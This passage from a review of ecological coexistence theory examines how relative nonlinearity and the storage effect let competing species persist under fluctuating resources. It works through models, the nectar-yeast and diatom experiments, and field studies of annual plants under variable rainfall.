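The batches come from outside, but the consumers influence the fluctuations because their feeding determines how long each batch stays rich. When the opportunist is common, it depletes each batch quickly, so the resource spends a larger share of the time at the low concentrations that suit the gleaner. When the gleaner is common, the resource stays rich for a larger share of the time.

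Coexistence under a pulsed supply can also come from a storage effect instead of relative nonlinearity. In *Coexistence and Extinction in Flow-Kick Systems*, Schreiber (2025) attributes coexistence to a storage effect in a model of two *E. coli* strains that resist different antibiotics. Each strain's growth depends only on which antibiotic is present. Whenever the culture reaches a certain density, the experimenters dilute it into fresh medium with the other antibiotic. When one strain is common, the culture reaches that density quickly in the medium that suits that strain and slowly in the other. The culture therefore spends more time in the other medium, which can benefit a rare strain that does well there.

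Abrams and Holt thought that external fluctuations would usually allow coexistence only over a restricted range. They expected the same difficulty for a third species in a cycling community, because the most efficient consumer causes the cycles and the others barely affect it, so for them the fluctuations are effectively external. Zicarelli had proved that any number of predators can share one prey, but Abrams and Holt considered more than three unlikely if the species differ only in the shape of their responses.

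Abrams (2004), in *When Does Periodic Variation in Resource Growth Allow Robust Coexistence*, examined external fluctuations in more detail, with a linear and a nonlinear consumer on a resource whose growth rate varies periodically. When the two responses differ greatly, coexistence is most likely if the resource is a living population and the consumers are relatively inefficient at reducing it. In most cases, the range is also wider in two circumstances:

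- The linear consumer's numbers respond faster to the resource than the nonlinear consumer's do.
- The environmental cycle is much longer than the shortest time in which the consumers can double.

If the resource is alive, the nonlinear consumer may cause its own cycles. Abrams found that environmental cycles can strengthen or disrupt these, so the combined effect can be very different from the sum of their separate effects. This may help explain why few experiments had demonstrated the mechanism. For instance, an experiment that supplies a non-living nutrient in fast pulses would be poorly suited to showing it.

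### Random variation

*The Competitive Exclusion Principle in Stochastic Environments* (Hening and Nguyen, 2018) considers random variation in the consumers' own growth rates. The resource in its model is abiotic, so what a consumer holds becomes available again as soon as that consumer dies.

By an exclusion theorem, at least one species dies out with probability one if there are more species than resources, growth is linear in the resources, and the random variation in each species' per-capita growth rate has a constant strength, σ. Random variation raises the mean resource level under each resident, but it also reduces every species' long-run growth, including an invader's, as much as an extra death rate of σ²/2 would. It can change which species wins, but it cannot enable all the species to persist.

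The result changes if species 1 has a saturating response. Hening and Nguyen let random variation affect species 1 but not species 2, whose response is linear. The resource therefore fluctuates, and its mean level rises, only when species 1 is resident. They prove that some range of death rates for species 2 always allows both species to persist. The condition for coexistence has the same form as in the Armstrong–McGehee model, R*₁ < R*₂ < R̄, except that R*₁ includes the extra death rate of σ²/2.

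The proof shows that a range exists but not that it is wide. It also assumes that only species 1 is exposed to the random variation, which builds in the difference in fluctuations that relative nonlinearity requires. Weather that affected both species equally might not produce that difference. The paper's numerical example is also biologically unrealistic, because species 1 would keep growing even with no resource left.

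Two species with linear growth can also coexist if the environment switches at random between different states. Hening and Nguyen give an example in which the same species would win in either environment:

| | R* of species A | R* of species B |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Environment 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

When environment 1 switches to environment 2, the resource may still be close to 3. Species B uses a surplus more efficiently in environment 2 and grows faster than species A until the resource falls to 0.3. Repeated switching gives species B enough periods of faster growth to persist. The coexistence is fragile. Both species have invasion growth rates of only about 0.005, although when the resource is at 3 in environment 2, species A grows at a rate of about 6 and species B at about 11. Growth is linear in the resource within each environment, so the coexistence does not depend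 on curvature.

### Whether evolution preserves the differences

Even a wide coexistence bandwidth is of little use in the long run if natural selection makes the two species more alike. Hartig, Münkemüller and colleagues (2014), in *On the Sympatric Evolution and Evolutionary Stability of Coexistence by Relative Nonlinearity*, tested this with models in which species share one habitat and generations do not overlap. In the main model, each species multiplies every generation by

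(1 − d)r / [1 + (r − 1)(N/K)^β]

Here N is the total number of individuals across all species, K is the carrying capacity of the habitat, r is the maximum rate of multiplication, and d is the fraction that dies regardless of crowding. The exponent β (b in the paper) determines how strongly a species reacts to crowding and is the only trait that differs between species.

A high β means fast growth in an uncrowded habitat and a severe crash in an overcrowded one. With r = 5 and d = 0.05, the model gives these multiplication rates:

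| Crowding | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| N is half of K | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| N is 1.5 times K | 0.68 | 0.15 |

A population fluctuates on its own when β is above about 2.5. A species with a high β overshoots the carrying capacity when it is common and then crashes. This favours a low-β competitor, which loses less in the crash. When the low-β species is common, total numbers stay just below the carrying capacity, and the high-β species can increase. In simulations that followed each individual, some of these pairs lasted up to 10,000 times longer than pairs of identical species, in which one species eventually dies out by chance.

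Coexistence broke down when Hartig and colleagues allowed β to mutate. In one simulation, species with β = 0.9 and β = 5.4 persisted together for 300,000 generations without mutation. Once mutation began, they quickly evolved out of the range in which they could coexist. One died out, and the other evolved an intermediate β, close to the value at which fluctuations begin. An intermediate type can invade either extreme type and can't be invaded by them. Two other standard models of crowding also had a single intermediate strategy that no other could invade.

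Coexistence evolved only when the researchers altered the trade-off so that intermediate types did badly. Selection then split a single population into two types that coexisted through relative nonlinearity. But the alteration had to suit the values of r and d, and the researchers could not think of any natural process that would produce it across many environments.

These models have a constant resource supply, so they do not cover predator-prey cycles, the best-known setting for the mechanism. Hartig and colleagues cite two studies that do. Kisdi and Liu found in 2006 that evolution of the handling time, the time a predator spends on each prey item, can destroy the coexistence of cycling predators. In 2007 Geritz, Kisdi and Yan found that some trade-offs do allow evolution towards coexistence but are difficult to construct. A study of flowering times in plants, which used a trade-off measured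 from data, found no conditions under which relative nonlinearity would evolve. The storage effect seems somewhat easier for evolution to produce and maintain, although its conditions are also restrictive.

Species that evolved in different places could still meet and coexist through relative nonlinearity, at least temporarily. Abrams and Holt point out that large differences in response are most likely between distant relatives with different anatomy or physiology. Ecologists have studied competition between such species less than competition between close relatives. Distant relatives might also stay different for longer if their anatomy prevents either from evolving the intermediate response that would exclude the other.

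## Separating the mechanisms by simulation: the nectar-yeast experiment

Unlike a modeller, an experimenter usually doesn't know which mechanism keeps two species together. If both species persist when conditions fluctuate, and one excludes the other when conditions are constant, the fluctuations clearly matter. But they could act through relative nonlinearity (ΔN), the storage effect (ΔI), or a change in average growth that favours one species whether it is rare or common.

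*A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whether species can coexist from how they do so. Far fewer experiments address the second question. *What Have We Learned From Empirical Applications of Modern Coexistence Theory?* (Adler, Detto and colleagues, 2026) found 84 empirical studies that use Chesson's framework, but only 24 of them test particular mechanisms.

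### Coexistence with an unknown cause

In *The effect of environmental variation on stable coexistence of competitors*, Einum, Burton and colleagues (2026) kept two species of water flea, *Daphnia magna* and *D. pulex*, together in 46 glass jars and fed them algae. Some jars stayed at 17 °C, while others switched every week between 14 and 20 °C or between 10 and 24 °C. The researchers used weekly counts over about two months to estimate four competition coefficients, which measure how strongly an individual of each species slows the growth of its own species and of the other.

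These coefficients give the niche overlap:

overlap = √(product of the two between-species effects / product of the two within-species effects)

Overlap is 0 if the species do not affect each other, and 1 if competition between species is, on average, as strong as competition within them. Two species can coexist if their fitness ratio, a measure of how unequal they are as competitors, lies between the overlap and 1/overlap. To allow for uncertainty, Einum and colleagues also drew 500,000 random sets of coefficients from their estimates and counted how many met this condition.

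| Temperature | Overlap (lower limit) | Fitness ratio | 1/overlap (upper limit) | Draws that allow coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 17 °C | 0.69 | 1.17 | 1.45 | 91% |
| 14 and 20 °C | 0.43 | 1.69 | 2.33 | 97% |
| 10 and 24 °C | 0.31 | 1.64 | 3.25 | 99.9% |

Fluctuating temperatures made coexistence more secure, but according to the best estimates, the species could coexist even at a constant temperature. The fall in overlap is also little evidence about the mechanism, because the competition model does not include food, so any effect of temperature on feeding shows up as a change in the coefficients. Only the coefficients for effects on *D. pulex* changed. Between the constant jars and those with the widest temperature swings, its effect on itself rose by about 60%, and the effect of *D. magna* on it fell by about two-thirds.

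Relative nonlinearity could have contributed, because the jars received food three times a week and the amount of algae probably fluctuated. But the two species may also differ in how they respond to temperature, how well they eat bacteria, or how they divide energy between growth and reproduction. Einum and colleagues acknowledge that they could not distinguish between these explanations. To measure ΔN, they would have needed each species' growth curve and a record of the food supply with each species as resident.

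A treatment meant to add fluctuations can also change average conditions. In *Environmental complexity shapes maintenance of bacterial diversity through context-dependent interactions*, Gronniger, Larin-Henriquez and colleagues (2026) compared bacterial communities at room temperature with others that cycled between 21 and 30 °C. They accept that any difference could be due to the extra warmth.

In 2005, Descamps-Julien and Gonzalez grew two diatoms, *Cyclotella pseudostelligera* and *Fragilaria crotonensis*, in a chemostat, a vessel with a steady inflow of nutrients and an equal outflow of culture. Both needed the same silicate. They coexisted when the temperature rose and fell between 12 and 24 °C over 60 days, but not when it was constant. Descamps-Julien and Gonzalez argued for a storage effect and ruled out relative nonlinearity because the diatoms did not generate resource fluctuations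 of their own.

This reason was not sufficient, because externally imposed fluctuations can also produce relative nonlinearity, as Ellner, Snyder and Adler (2016) point out in *How to quantify the temporal storage effect using simulations instead of math*. But the 2005 study had measured how each diatom's growth depends on temperature and silicate, so Ellner and colleagues could build a model and remove the mechanisms from it.

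### Removing one mechanism at a time

The 2016 method measures the storage effect. Ellner, Snyder and colleagues (2018), in *An Expanded Modern Coexistence Theory for Empirical Applications*, extended it to other mechanisms. For two species on one resource, the calculation has six steps:

1. Fit a model in which each species' growth depends on the environment, E, and on competition, C.
2. Simulate the resident until it settles into its usual dynamics, with the invader too rare to affect anything. Record E and C for both species throughout.
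3. Calculate the average growth rate of each species. The resident's should be zero, which is a useful check.
4. Calculate the averages again with the values of E shuffled in time and C unchanged. E varies as much as before, but no longer covaries with C.
5. Calculate them a third time with the resource constant at its mean level.
6. Subtract the resident's growth from the invader's in each case. The first difference minus the second is ΔI, and the second minus the third is ΔN.

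The earlier example with two resource levels needs only a small change to include both mechanisms. Species 1 is resident, and the resource alternates between 0.5 and 2. Temperature now affects species 1's maximum growth rate, which is 1.3 per day when the resource is 0.5 and 0.7 when it is 2. Its half-saturation constant is still 1, and its death rate is 0.45. Species 2 grows at 0.4R − 0.48 at any temperature.

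| Calculation | Species 2 (invader) | Species 1 (resident) | Invader minus resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Covariance removed | 0.020 | 0.050 | −0.030 |
| Resource constant at 1.25 | 0.020 | 0.106 | −0.086 |

ΔI is therefore 0.020 − (−0.030) = 0.050 per day, and ΔN is −0.030 − (−0.086) = 0.056. The remaining −0.086 is species 2's disadvantage at the mean resource level. Species 2 needs both mechanisms to overcome this disadvantage and invade.

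Species 2's own growth rate is the same in all three rows. In this example, both mechanisms act entirely by reducing the resident's growth rate, so a calculation based only on the invader's growth rate would not detect them.

In the last row, the resident (species 1) grows at 0.106 per day, which it could not do indefinitely. In a real experiment with a steady resource, it would multiply and eat the surplus until the resource fell to about 0.82. Ellner and colleagues explain that the calculation must leave out this adjustment, because including it would mix the direct effect of the fluctuations with the effects of a change in the resident's numbers. The decomposition therefore does not predict what would happen if an experimenter stopped the fluctuations.

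### The diatoms again

For the diatoms, the simulations gave invasion growth rates of 0.061 per day for *Fragilaria* and 0.007 for *Cyclotella*. The storage effect contributed 0.042 of the rate for *Fragilaria* and 0.003 for *Cyclotella*, so both species could have invaded without it. *Fragilaria* benefited more because *Cyclotella* is more sensitive to temperature. When resident, *Cyclotella* quickly depletes the silicate whenever the temperature suits it, which limits its own growth.

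Figures from Ellner and colleagues show that relative nonlinearity hinders *Fragilaria* and has almost no effect on *Cyclotella*, although they suggested in 2016 that it must be essential because the storage effect alone could not explain the coexistence. When *Cyclotella* is resident, fluctuations in silicate reduce *Fragilaria*'s average growth by 0.18 per day and *Cyclotella*'s by 0.13, so the unscaled ΔN for *Fragilaria* is about −0.06. When *Fragilaria* is resident, silicate hardly fluctuates, so ΔN for *Cyclotella* is close to zero.

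Ellner and colleagues withdrew the suggestion in 2018. They had overlooked the effect of averaging over temperature itself. *Cyclotella*'s maximum growth rate falls steeply at high temperatures while *Fragilaria*'s stays high, so their average growth over a temperature cycle differs from their growth at the average temperature. The expanded method gives this effect its own term. It splits average growth into five parts:

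- growth at the mean temperature and mean silicate level
- the effect of variation in silicate alone
- the effect of variation in temperature alone
- the extra effect when both vary independently
- the effect of their covariance

The third part can make up for a species' disadvantage, but it cannot stabilize coexistence because, as Adler and colleagues note, it gives a species no advantage from being rare. Any measurement of ΔN has to separate this part from the effect of the fluctuating resource.

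These results describe the model more than the original cultures. Contamination meant that the 2005 experiment produced reliable data for only one temperature cycle.

### Why the scaling factors are disputed

The worked example weighted the growth of the resident and the invader equally. Chesson's usual scaling instead multiplies the resident's terms by a factor q, the ratio of the invader's slope to the resident's.

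A curve has a different slope at each resource level, so the result depends on the level at which the researcher measures the slope. In the example, q is 2.03 at the mean resource level of 1.25, but 1.32 at a level of 0.82, where species 1 would have zero growth at its average temperature.

| q | ΔI | ΔN | Remainder | Invasion growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.09 | 0.02 |
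| 1.32 | 0.07 | 0.07 | −0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.19 | 0.02 |

If the fluctuations were very small, the choice of level would hardly matter. Here it changes both mechanisms by about half.

With several residents, the right scaling factors can be unclear. Ellner and colleagues give an example in which two residents respond to the same limiting factor as the invader. Scaling factors of 1/4 and 1/6 describe the relationship exactly, but so do 5 and −3. The second pair would be misleading because a negative factor treats a competitor as if it helped the invader. They suggest comparing each species when rare with the same species when common, which requires no scaling factors.

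### Four yeasts in artificial nectar

Letten, Dhami and colleagues applied the simulation method to four yeasts that live in flower nectar, and tested the model's predictions by growing the yeasts together (*Species coexistence through simultaneous fluctuation-dependent mechanisms*, 2018). The species were *Metschnikowia reukaufii*, *M. koreensis*, *M. gruessii* and *Starmerella bombicola*, all from the flowers of one shrub species in California.

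Pollinators carry these yeasts from flower to flower. Each new flower provides fresh amino acids, which the yeasts use up, so the supply repeatedly rises and falls. Sugar concentration also differs between flowers. Sugar affects the yeasts mainly through osmotic pressure, which draws water out of their cells, and some species tolerate this better than others. The amino acids are therefore the fluctuating resource required for relative nonlinearity, while the differences in sugar provide the changing environment that a storage effect needs.

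The researchers first grew each species alone in 10-microlitre drops of artificial nectar with 10, 30 or 50% sucrose. They used at least eight amino-acid concentrations, from 0 to 3.16 millimoles per litre, and 1,152 cultures in the main set. For each species and sucrose level, they fitted a saturating growth curve, µR/(R + H), where µ is the maximum growth rate, R is the amino-acid concentration and H is the concentration at which growth is half its maximum. In two pairs of species, the species with the higher maximum growth rate at 10% sucrose had the lower maximum growth rate at 50%.

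Next, they simulated all six pairs. Every 48 hours, 20% of the cells moved to fresh nectar and the rest were lost, which is equivalent to a steady death rate of about 0.034 per hour. The sucrose level either stayed at 10, 30 or 50%, or switched between 10 and 50% at each transfer. No pair coexisted at a constant sucrose level, but two did when it switched: *M. reukaufii* with *M. koreensis*, and *M. gruessii* with *S. bombicola*.

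In the first pair, *M. reukaufii* corresponds to species 1, which has the lower average R* and the more saturating response, and *M. koreensis* corresponds to species 2. *M. koreensis* needed ΔN to invade *M. reukaufii*, and *M. reukaufii* needed ΔI to invade *M. koreensis*.

| Mechanisms present | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither | *M. reukaufii* excludes *M. koreensis* |
| Storage effect only | *M. reukaufii* excludes *M. koreensis* |
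| Relative nonlinearity only | *M. koreensis* excludes *M. reukaufii* |
| Both | Both persist |

The storage effect helped only *M. reukaufii* because that species is less sensitive to sugar than *M. koreensis*. As a resident, *M. reukaufii* competes about as strongly in weak nectar as in strong, so *M. koreensis* does not face weaker competition in the nectar that suits it. When *M. koreensis* is the resident, competition is strongest in the nectar that suits it, which limits its own growth.

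Relative nonlinearity helped *M. koreensis* as an invader more than it harmed *M. reukaufii* as an invader, so it had some stabilizing effect. But it mostly shifted the advantage towards *M. koreensis*, which would have made that species the winner without the storage effect. The pulses also raised the mean amino-acid level, which further reduced the gap between the species. Letten and colleagues count this further reduction as part of the average fitness difference rather than ΔN.

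In the second pair, *M. gruessii* could invade without either mechanism, while *S. bombicola* could invade only with both. In the other four pairs, the storage effect was weak or absent, and relative nonlinearity reduced the differences between the species considerably, but not enough for them to coexist.

### What happened in the cultures

The mixed cultures ran for 24 days, or 12 transfers, with four replicates per treatment. The outcomes matched the predictions in 20 of the 24 combinations of species pair and sucrose treatment (83%).

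*M. reukaufii* and *M. koreensis* coexisted in three of four replicates when the sucrose level switched. At a constant 10 or 30% sucrose, *M. koreensis* excluded *M. reukaufii* in every replicate, as predicted. At a constant 50%, *M. reukaufii* had nearly excluded *M. koreensis* after eight days, but *M. koreensis* then recovered and excluded *M. reukaufii* in one replicate. Letten and colleagues suspect that rapid evolution, which their model does not include, caused the recovery.

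The second predicted coexistence did not occur. *M. gruessii* excluded *S. bombicola* both when the sucrose level switched and at a constant 10%, and neither species survived at 50%. *S. bombicola* was the more efficient competitor for amino acids at 10%, so its exclusion there may mean that the two species affect each other in some way other than through their food.

Three months later, the researchers repeated the successful case with eight more cultures. Both species were present in all eight until day 16, but in only four on day 24. Over both experiments, the pair coexisted in 7 of 12 cultures. The losses could be due to chance or slow exclusion, and 24 days is too short to tell which.

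### Was the older view wrong?

Letten and colleagues say that their results "falsify the common assumption that relative nonlinearity is of negligible importance". Adler and colleagues criticise the field for rarely validating its models rigorously, but Letten and colleagues took their growth curves from species grown alone and tested their model on separate mixed cultures.

However, the 83% success rate is less convincing as evidence for coexistence, because nearly all of the correct predictions were that at least one species would disappear. Only one of the two predicted coexistences occurred. The cultures also started with both species at similar densities, so the experiment did not directly test whether either could recover from rarity.

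The experiment did not test relative nonlinearity separately, because amino acids arrived in pulses in every treatment, including those with constant sucrose. It shows that switching the sucrose level allowed *M. reukaufii* and *M. koreensis* to coexist for a time, but only the model provides evidence that they also needed fluctuations in amino acids. A direct test would supply amino acids at a steady rate while the sucrose level continued to switch.

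How much each mechanism contributed is also uncertain. Letten and colleagues set all scaling factors to 1 in their main analysis, then repeated it with factors calculated from the growth curves. In the second analysis, the storage effect supplied just under a quarter of *M. reukaufii*'s invasion growth rate, and the species no longer needed it. The contribution of relative nonlinearity to *M. koreensis* rose by 25%. Relative nonlinearity alone would then apparently have been enough for coexistence. The researchers warn that these values changed with choices that should make no difference according to the theory.

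Sucrose affected the half-saturation constants as well as the maximum growth rates, so shuffling the maximum growth rates also removes their covariance with the half-saturation constants. The calculation counts the effect of that covariance as part of the storage effect, even though it has nothing to do with competitors.

Despite these problems, ΔN was substantial in the simulations of all six pairs and sometimes exceeded ΔI. This is good evidence against assuming that relative nonlinearity is negligible when organisms with saturating growth receive their food in pulses. It does not refute Chesson's more careful view that the mechanism mainly modifies the effects of others. In four pairs, relative nonlinearity made the competitors more equal without allowing them to coexist. A fifth pair was predicted to coexist but did not. The experimental support for relative nonlinearity as a stabilizing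 mechanism in these yeasts therefore comes from a single pair, which persisted in 7 of 12 cultures.

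## Plant communities under variable rainfall

Ecologists who work with wild plants rarely know how much water each plant receives, so they usually can't measure growth at known resource concentrations, as the yeast researchers could with amino acids. Instead, they sow competitors at different densities under different amounts of rain, count the seeds, and fit a model of how many seeds each species produces. Several of these studies report strong relative nonlinearity, but they use the term for the effect of averaging over competition coefficients that change with the weather, which can be calculated without measuring a resource.

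### The annual-plant model

Annual plants live for one growing season and survive between seasons as seeds. If N_i is the number of seeds of species i in the soil at the start of a season, then the number a year later, divided by N_i, is

s_i(1 − p_i) + λ_i p_i / (1 + α_ii p_i N_i + α_ij p_j N_j)

The first part covers seeds that stay dormant. Here p is the fraction of seeds that germinates (g in most papers), and s is the fraction of the remaining seeds that survives the year. In the second part, λ_i is the number of seeds a plant of species i produces without competitors. α_ii measures how strongly each plant of species i reduces seed production in its own species, and α_ij measures how strongly each plant of species j reduces seed production in species i. The growth rate is the logarithm of the whole expression.

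Researchers estimate a separate λ and α for each type of year, such as wet and dry. They then run the model through a historical sequence of years and use the simulation method of Ellner and colleagues to split each invasion growth rate into four parts:

| Part | What varies between years |
|---|---|
| Δ0 | Nothing: λ and α stay at their averages |
| Δα | Only the competition coefficients |
| Δλ | Only seed production without competitors |
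| Δαλ | The remainder when both vary, which includes the storage effect |

Each part is the invader's value minus the resident's. These studies call Δα relative nonlinearity in competition. Hallett, Shoemaker and colleagues (2019), in *Rainfall variability maintains grass-forb species coexistence*, describe the parts as "analogous although not equivalent" to Chesson's. Δλ is further removed because it concerns a direct response to the weather, like the diatoms' response to temperature.

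### How Δα differs from ΔN

An invented pair of species shows the difference. Wet and dry years are equally common, and all seeds germinate. The resident has λ = 11 and α = 0.1 in every year, so it stays at 100 seeds per plot. The invader has λ = 5 in every year. The resident has no effect on the invader in dry years, but in wet years it affects the invader as strongly as it affects itself.

| Type of year | α on the invader | Invader multiplies by | Growth rate |
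|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 5 | +1.61 |
| Wet | 0.1 | 0.45 | −0.79 |
| Average of the two growth rates | | | +0.41 |
| Constant, with the average α | 0.05 | 0.83 | −0.18 |

Δ0 is therefore −0.18 and Δα is +0.59. The invader needs the variation in α to persist.

Suppose these plants compete for light and the resident casts the same shade every year. The variance in light is then zero, and so is the resource-based ΔN. The invader persists because the rain changes how badly shade harms it. In the earlier example with two resource levels, by contrast, each species kept the same growth curve and only the resource changed.

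Δα can still represent a real cause of coexistence. *The dimensionality of plant–plant competition* describes a model of two annual species that are identical except that one is less sensitive to neighbours in wet conditions and the other in dry conditions. They can coexist if the environment varies, but not if it is always wet or always dry.

Δα and ΔN can also be related. Rain may change a fitted coefficient by changing the amount of water the plants compete for, and Δα then includes some of the resource-based effect. Δα can miss that effect entirely if α is constant but seed production varies. The resident's numbers then fluctuate, and competition fluctuates with them, but Δα is zero by definition.

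Jensen's inequality helps explain the sign of Δα. Each further increase in α reduces the invader's growth by less than the one before, so at a constant density of the resident, variation in α raises the invader's average growth. Variation in the resident's competition with itself likewise raises the resident's average growth, and the calculation of Δα subtracts that gain. Δα therefore tends to be positive when the competition the invader faces varies more than competition within the resident species.

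### Where variable competition helped

In California's annual grasslands, grasses dominate in some years and forbs (broad-leaved herbs) in others. Hallett and colleagues tested whether rainfall maintains both, using the wild oat *Avena barbata* and the forb *Erodium botrys*. In the 2014–15 season they sowed the two species in 160 small plots in the Sierra Nevada foothills, at two densities and in five proportions. Retractable roofs kept about half the rain off some plots in autumn, some in spring and some in both seasons, while the remaining plots had no rain excluded.

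They classified every year from 1896 to 2016 by its autumn and spring rainfall, then averaged the growth of each species when rare across the last 72 years of that record. Half of all years were dry in both seasons, 26% were wet in both, and each of the two mixed types made up 12%. *Avena* could invade in all four types of year, but *Erodium* could invade only when the autumn was dry. Both species could invade under the historical sequence of years.

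Δα made the largest contribution to *Erodium*'s growth when rare, while Δλ and the term containing the storage effect slightly reduced it. For *Avena*, the term containing the storage effect increased growth when rare, and Δα slightly reduced it. Hallett and colleagues call a term stabilizing if it raises the growth of the species in question. Δα was also stabilizing by the stricter definition, which uses the mean over both species, because *Erodium* gained much more than *Avena* lost.

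Hallett and colleagues conclude that variability was integral to coexistence. Their calculations support a weaker claim, because both species could also invade under constant average conditions. *Erodium* needs dry autumns, but the average conditions already include their effect. *Erodium*'s estimated seed production without competitors was 157 per plant in years when only the autumn was dry, with a standard error of 835. These years make up an eighth of the record but contribute about 19 of the 31 seeds per plant under average conditions.

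The estimated coefficients only partly support the proposed explanation that early drought frees *Erodium* from competition with *Avena*. *Avena*'s estimated effect on *Erodium* was weakest (0.01) when both seasons were dry, but strongest (0.22, standard error 1.30) when only the autumn was dry. The published estimates also imply that *Erodium*'s seed numbers would fall by about 3% a year in a constantly wet climate even without *Avena*, so competition is not the only reason it does poorly in wet years.

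A greenhouse experiment in southern China showed a similar pattern among more species. For *Rainfall variability promotes coexistence mainly through fluctuating competition*, Lin and Chu grew eight annual herbs from old fields in Guangdong under four rainfall regimes derived from 120 years of local records: wet throughout, dry throughout, dry before the flood season, and dry after it. Of the 28 possible pairs, seven coexisted in simulations of the historical rainfall sequence, but only two did under constant average rainfall.

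When Lin and Chu removed the variation in competition coefficients, four of "the five coexisting pairs" no longer coexisted. Removing the variation in the species' direct responses to rain changed none of the outcomes. Their summary does not identify the five pairs or reconcile them with the seven. They may be the pairs that coexisted only under variable rainfall, since seven minus two is five, but this is a guess. According to the abstract of the full study, *Interannual rainfall variability promotes species coexistence primarily through relative nonlinearity* (2026), variation in direct responses made a smaller positive contribution to coexistence, while the interaction between the two kinds of variation tended to hinder it.

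Zepeda and Martorell (2019), in *Fluctuation-independent niche differentiation and relative non-linearity are the main drivers of coexistence*, also identify relative nonlinearity as one of two main causes of coexistence in a species-rich grassland. *Phylogenetic relatedness determines the strength of stable coexistence* fits a model to 19 species of a semiarid grassland. The paper predicted that relative nonlinearity would be stronger between close relatives, because their good and bad years coincide and competition therefore fluctuates more. The populations of close relatives did rise and fall together more closely.

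### Where it mostly did harm

Muehleisen, White and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness differences override variation-dependent coexistence mechanisms in California grasslands*, worked at the same site as Hallett and colleagues but got very different results. They wanted to know why native forbs have largely disappeared from a grassland with such variable rain. In autumn 2016 they sowed three introduced grasses, *Avena fatua*, *Bromus hordeaceus* and *Vulpia myuros*, and two native forbs, *Lasthenia californica* and the California poppy, *Eschscholzia californica*. Roofs covered eight plots during autumn storms, and another eight plots had no roofs. In these plots, a few plants of each species grew among dense or sparse stands of each competitor.

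No pair could coexist in either treatment, and variation between wet and dry autumns did not change that. Averaged over all pairs, Δ0 was −1.09, which means that an invader's numbers would shrink to about a third each year under average conditions. Variation in rainfall added only 0.09 in total. The averages conceal one exceptional species (standard errors in brackets):

| Invader | Δα | Δαλ |
|---|---|---|
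| All five species | +0.14 (0.33) | +0.09 (0.28) |
| *Vulpia* | +2.37 (0.06) | −1.61 (0.46) |
| The other four | −0.42 (0.22) | +0.51 (0.24) |

*Vulpia* tolerates drought, and its competition coefficients with the other species were about ten times lower in the dry treatment. For the other four species, Δα was negative on average. This could happen if residents compete strongly with themselves in some years and weakly in others, or if they are most numerous in the years when they suppress invaders most.

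The evidence for the storage effect is less uniform than the table suggests. According to the abstract, it had a moderate stabilizing effect on four of the five species. The discussion lists only three, *A. fatua*, *B. hordeaceus* and *L. californica*, and describes the effect as irrelevant for the poppy. Neither mechanism helped the native forbs much. When they invaded *Vulpia*, a loss through Δα cancelled their gain from the storage effect. The average Δ0 was −2.07 for *Lasthenia* and −3.06 for the poppy, so rainfall variation would have had to help them far more than it did to offset this.

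### Why the results disagree

The two Californian studies agree better when compared species by species. In both, a drought-tolerant plant (*Erodium* or *Vulpia*) gained from Δα, and a fast-growing wild oat gained from the term containing the storage effect. Muehleisen and colleagues suggest that drought-tolerant species escape competition in dry years, whereas fast-growing ones gain more by waiting as seeds for a wet year. This remains a hypothesis because the studies cover only one or two species of each kind.

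The studies also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the species:

| | Hallett and colleagues | Muehleisen and colleagues | Lin and Chu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Field, dry year | Field, wet year | Greenhouse |
| Types of year | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Effect of crowding | 1/(1 + αN) | 1/(1 + αN) | e^(−αN) |
| Germination | Varies slightly, for *Erodium* only | Same in all years | Recorded for each regime |

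Because 2016 was a wet year, halving the autumn rain produced only a typical dry autumn, drier than about three-quarters of those on record. Muehleisen and colleagues acknowledge that a harsher drought might have given the weaker competitors more of an advantage. A greenhouse experiment does not depend on one season's weather, but potted plants may compete differently from plants in a field.

The formula for crowding can matter even more. Lin and Chu used the Ricker model, in which a plant produces λe^(−αN) seeds. With an α of 0 in dry years and 0.024 in wet ones, this model reproduces the invented example exactly. The invader again grows at +1.61 and −0.79, for an average of +0.41. But its growth rate is now log 5 − 100α, which is linear in α, so the average α also gives a growth rate of +0.41.

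| Model | Δ0 | Δα | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + αN) | −0.18 | +0.59 | +0.41 |
| Ricker | +0.41 | 0 | +0.41 |

The two models give the same results for every wet and every dry year and differ only for an intermediate year that never occurs. Yet relative nonlinearity accounts for the invader's persistence in one model and not in the other. Dormant seeds would put some curvature back into the Ricker model, so Δα need not be zero in real data. Its size still depends on which formula is used, and measurements from wet and dry years alone may not be enough to choose one.

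If a species germinates less in years that favour its competitors, it avoids competition, which strengthens the storage effect. Muehleisen and colleagues left this response out for lack of data. *Variation in moisture duration as a driver of coexistence* included it for desert annuals, using germination responses derived from soil moisture experiments, and found that relative nonlinearity was minor compared with the storage effect.

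Finally, the coefficients are uncertain. In *The effects of temporal variation in precipitation on plant coexistence* (2023), Van Dyke reports that reduced rain hardly affected six Californian annuals grown alone, but changed the predicted outcome of competition for 10 of 15 pairs. This resembles Lin and Chu's finding that rain acts mainly through competition. In *To remain modern the coexistence program requires modern statistical rigour* (2024), Armitage reanalysed the data with seven models, three of which predicted withheld data better than the original model. Under Armitage's preferred alternative, only four pairs were more likely than not to change outcome, and two of those were not among Van Dyke's ten. The difference between rain's effects on competition and on seed production was no longer statistically significant.

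Even with the original model, the data clearly favoured either coexistence or exclusion in only 9 of 30 cases. Armitage did not examine Δα, but it depends on the same kind of coefficients. Hallett and colleagues checked their results by leaving out one of the four blocks at a time. This check probably understates the uncertainty when a standard error is five times the estimate.

### What a direct test would require

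A field test of the resource-based mechanism has to measure the resource. Both Californian teams recorded soil moisture, but they used it to check that the roofs worked and not to predict growth. For two annuals limited by water, a convincing test would have four parts:

1. Measure each species' growth at many levels of soil moisture, and show that the two curves cross and bend differently.
2. Show that each curve stays the same from year to year. If it shifts with the weather, a storage effect or a change in sensitivity could be responsible.
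3. Record soil moisture under established stands of each species. It should fluctuate more under the species with the more saturating response.
4. Sow each species at low density among the other, under natural rain and under the same total amount of water supplied evenly. After the residents have adjusted, the more linear species should be able to invade only under natural rain.

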